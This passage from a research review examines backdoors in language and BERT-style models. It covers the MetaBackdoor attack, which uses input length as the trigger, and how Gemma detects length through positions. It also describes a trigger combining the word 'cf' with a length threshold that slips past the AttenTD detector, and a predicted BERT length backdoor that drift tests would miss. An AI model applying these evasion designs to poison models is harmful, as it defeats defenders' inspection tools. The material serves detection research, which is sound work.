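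The defence also worked against triggers without a fixed word, although the developer's own triggers were all pairs of letters. For the syntax trigger, the refusal rate fell from 87.2% to 1.8% in Llama2 and from 88.5% to 1.8% in Qwen3. Kim and Lee did not measure attention for this trigger, so the role of attention is unknown. The result depended on the number of triggers the developer added. In a smaller Qwen3 model with the abusive backdoor, the syntax trigger's ASR was 99.1% with one added trigger, 0% with four and 81.7% with six.

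### A trigger with no words

*MetaBackdoor*, published in May 2026, uses the length of the input as the trigger. The attacker labels ordinary news articles above a certain length as "World", and nothing else distinguishes the poisoned examples. The attack reached an ASR of 99.5% on Gemma-3-4B, a generative model used here as a classifier. As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 91.4%.

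For comparison, the researchers trained a backdoor that responds to "cf" and estimated each token's contribution to the prediction. The contribution was concentrated on "cf" for this backdoor, but for the length backdoor it was spread over the words around and after the point where the text crossed the threshold, and those words differ in every article.

They then tested what the model uses to recognise length. Like many recent models, Gemma rotates its queries and keys according to their positions, so a score depends on the distance between two tokens. The researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers:

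- Adding 40 or 80 to every position left the share labelled "World" at 24.2%, the normal rate for such texts.
- Doubling the spacing between positions raised it to 81.7%.
- Tripling the spacing raised it to 100%.

With tripled spacing, the first and last tokens are 87 to 177 positions apart, about as far apart as in a real text above the threshold. Position numbers enter this kind of model through the attention scores, so attention must carry the signal even though no particular word attracts attention. The paper's main experiments don't include attention weights, so we don't know how the heads' patterns change.

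BERT could recognise length in another way. It adds a position vector to each token at the input, so the final [SEP] carries information about the text's length before the first layer, and many heads already attend to that token. A length backdoor in BERT might use these heads without changing where they attend, in which case a drift test would not detect it. *MetaBackdoor* did not test a BERT classifier, so this is only a prediction.

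An attacker can also make the backdoor require both a trigger word and a minimum input length. With enough training examples near the length threshold, the model in *MetaBackdoor* responded to "cf" only in long inputs. AttenTD, the 2022 detector, inserts its candidate words into sentences of 16 tokens. Even if "cf" were on its list, the label would not change in such short sentences, so AttenTD would not check the attention heads.

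### Which BERT findings carry over

Of the lessons from BERT classifiers, the warning that a large attention weight may have little effect on the output applies best here. In BERT, the evidence for it came mainly from heads that attend to [SEP] without affecting the label. The MB-Defense results extend the warning to attention on the trigger itself.

Rare-word triggers probably draw attention in generative models too, since "cf" received average attention weights of 0.37 and 0.48 in the two backdoored models. But the evidence is weaker than for BERT, where Lyu and colleagues compared hundreds of backdoored models with clean ones.

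The head counts and thresholds from BERT don't apply to generative models such as Llama2 and Qwen3. They treat all rows of the attention matrix alike, but under a causal mask the number of rows that can attend to the trigger depends on its position. The head types would also need new definitions, because these models have no [CLS] token and their attention sinks are usually at the start of the text.

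Drifting heads in BERT are concentrated in the last layers. The activation-patching study of language-switching triggers found a partly similar pattern, with most trigger heads in the upper layers. However, that study selected heads by the effect of their outputs, so those heads do not necessarily focus on the trigger.
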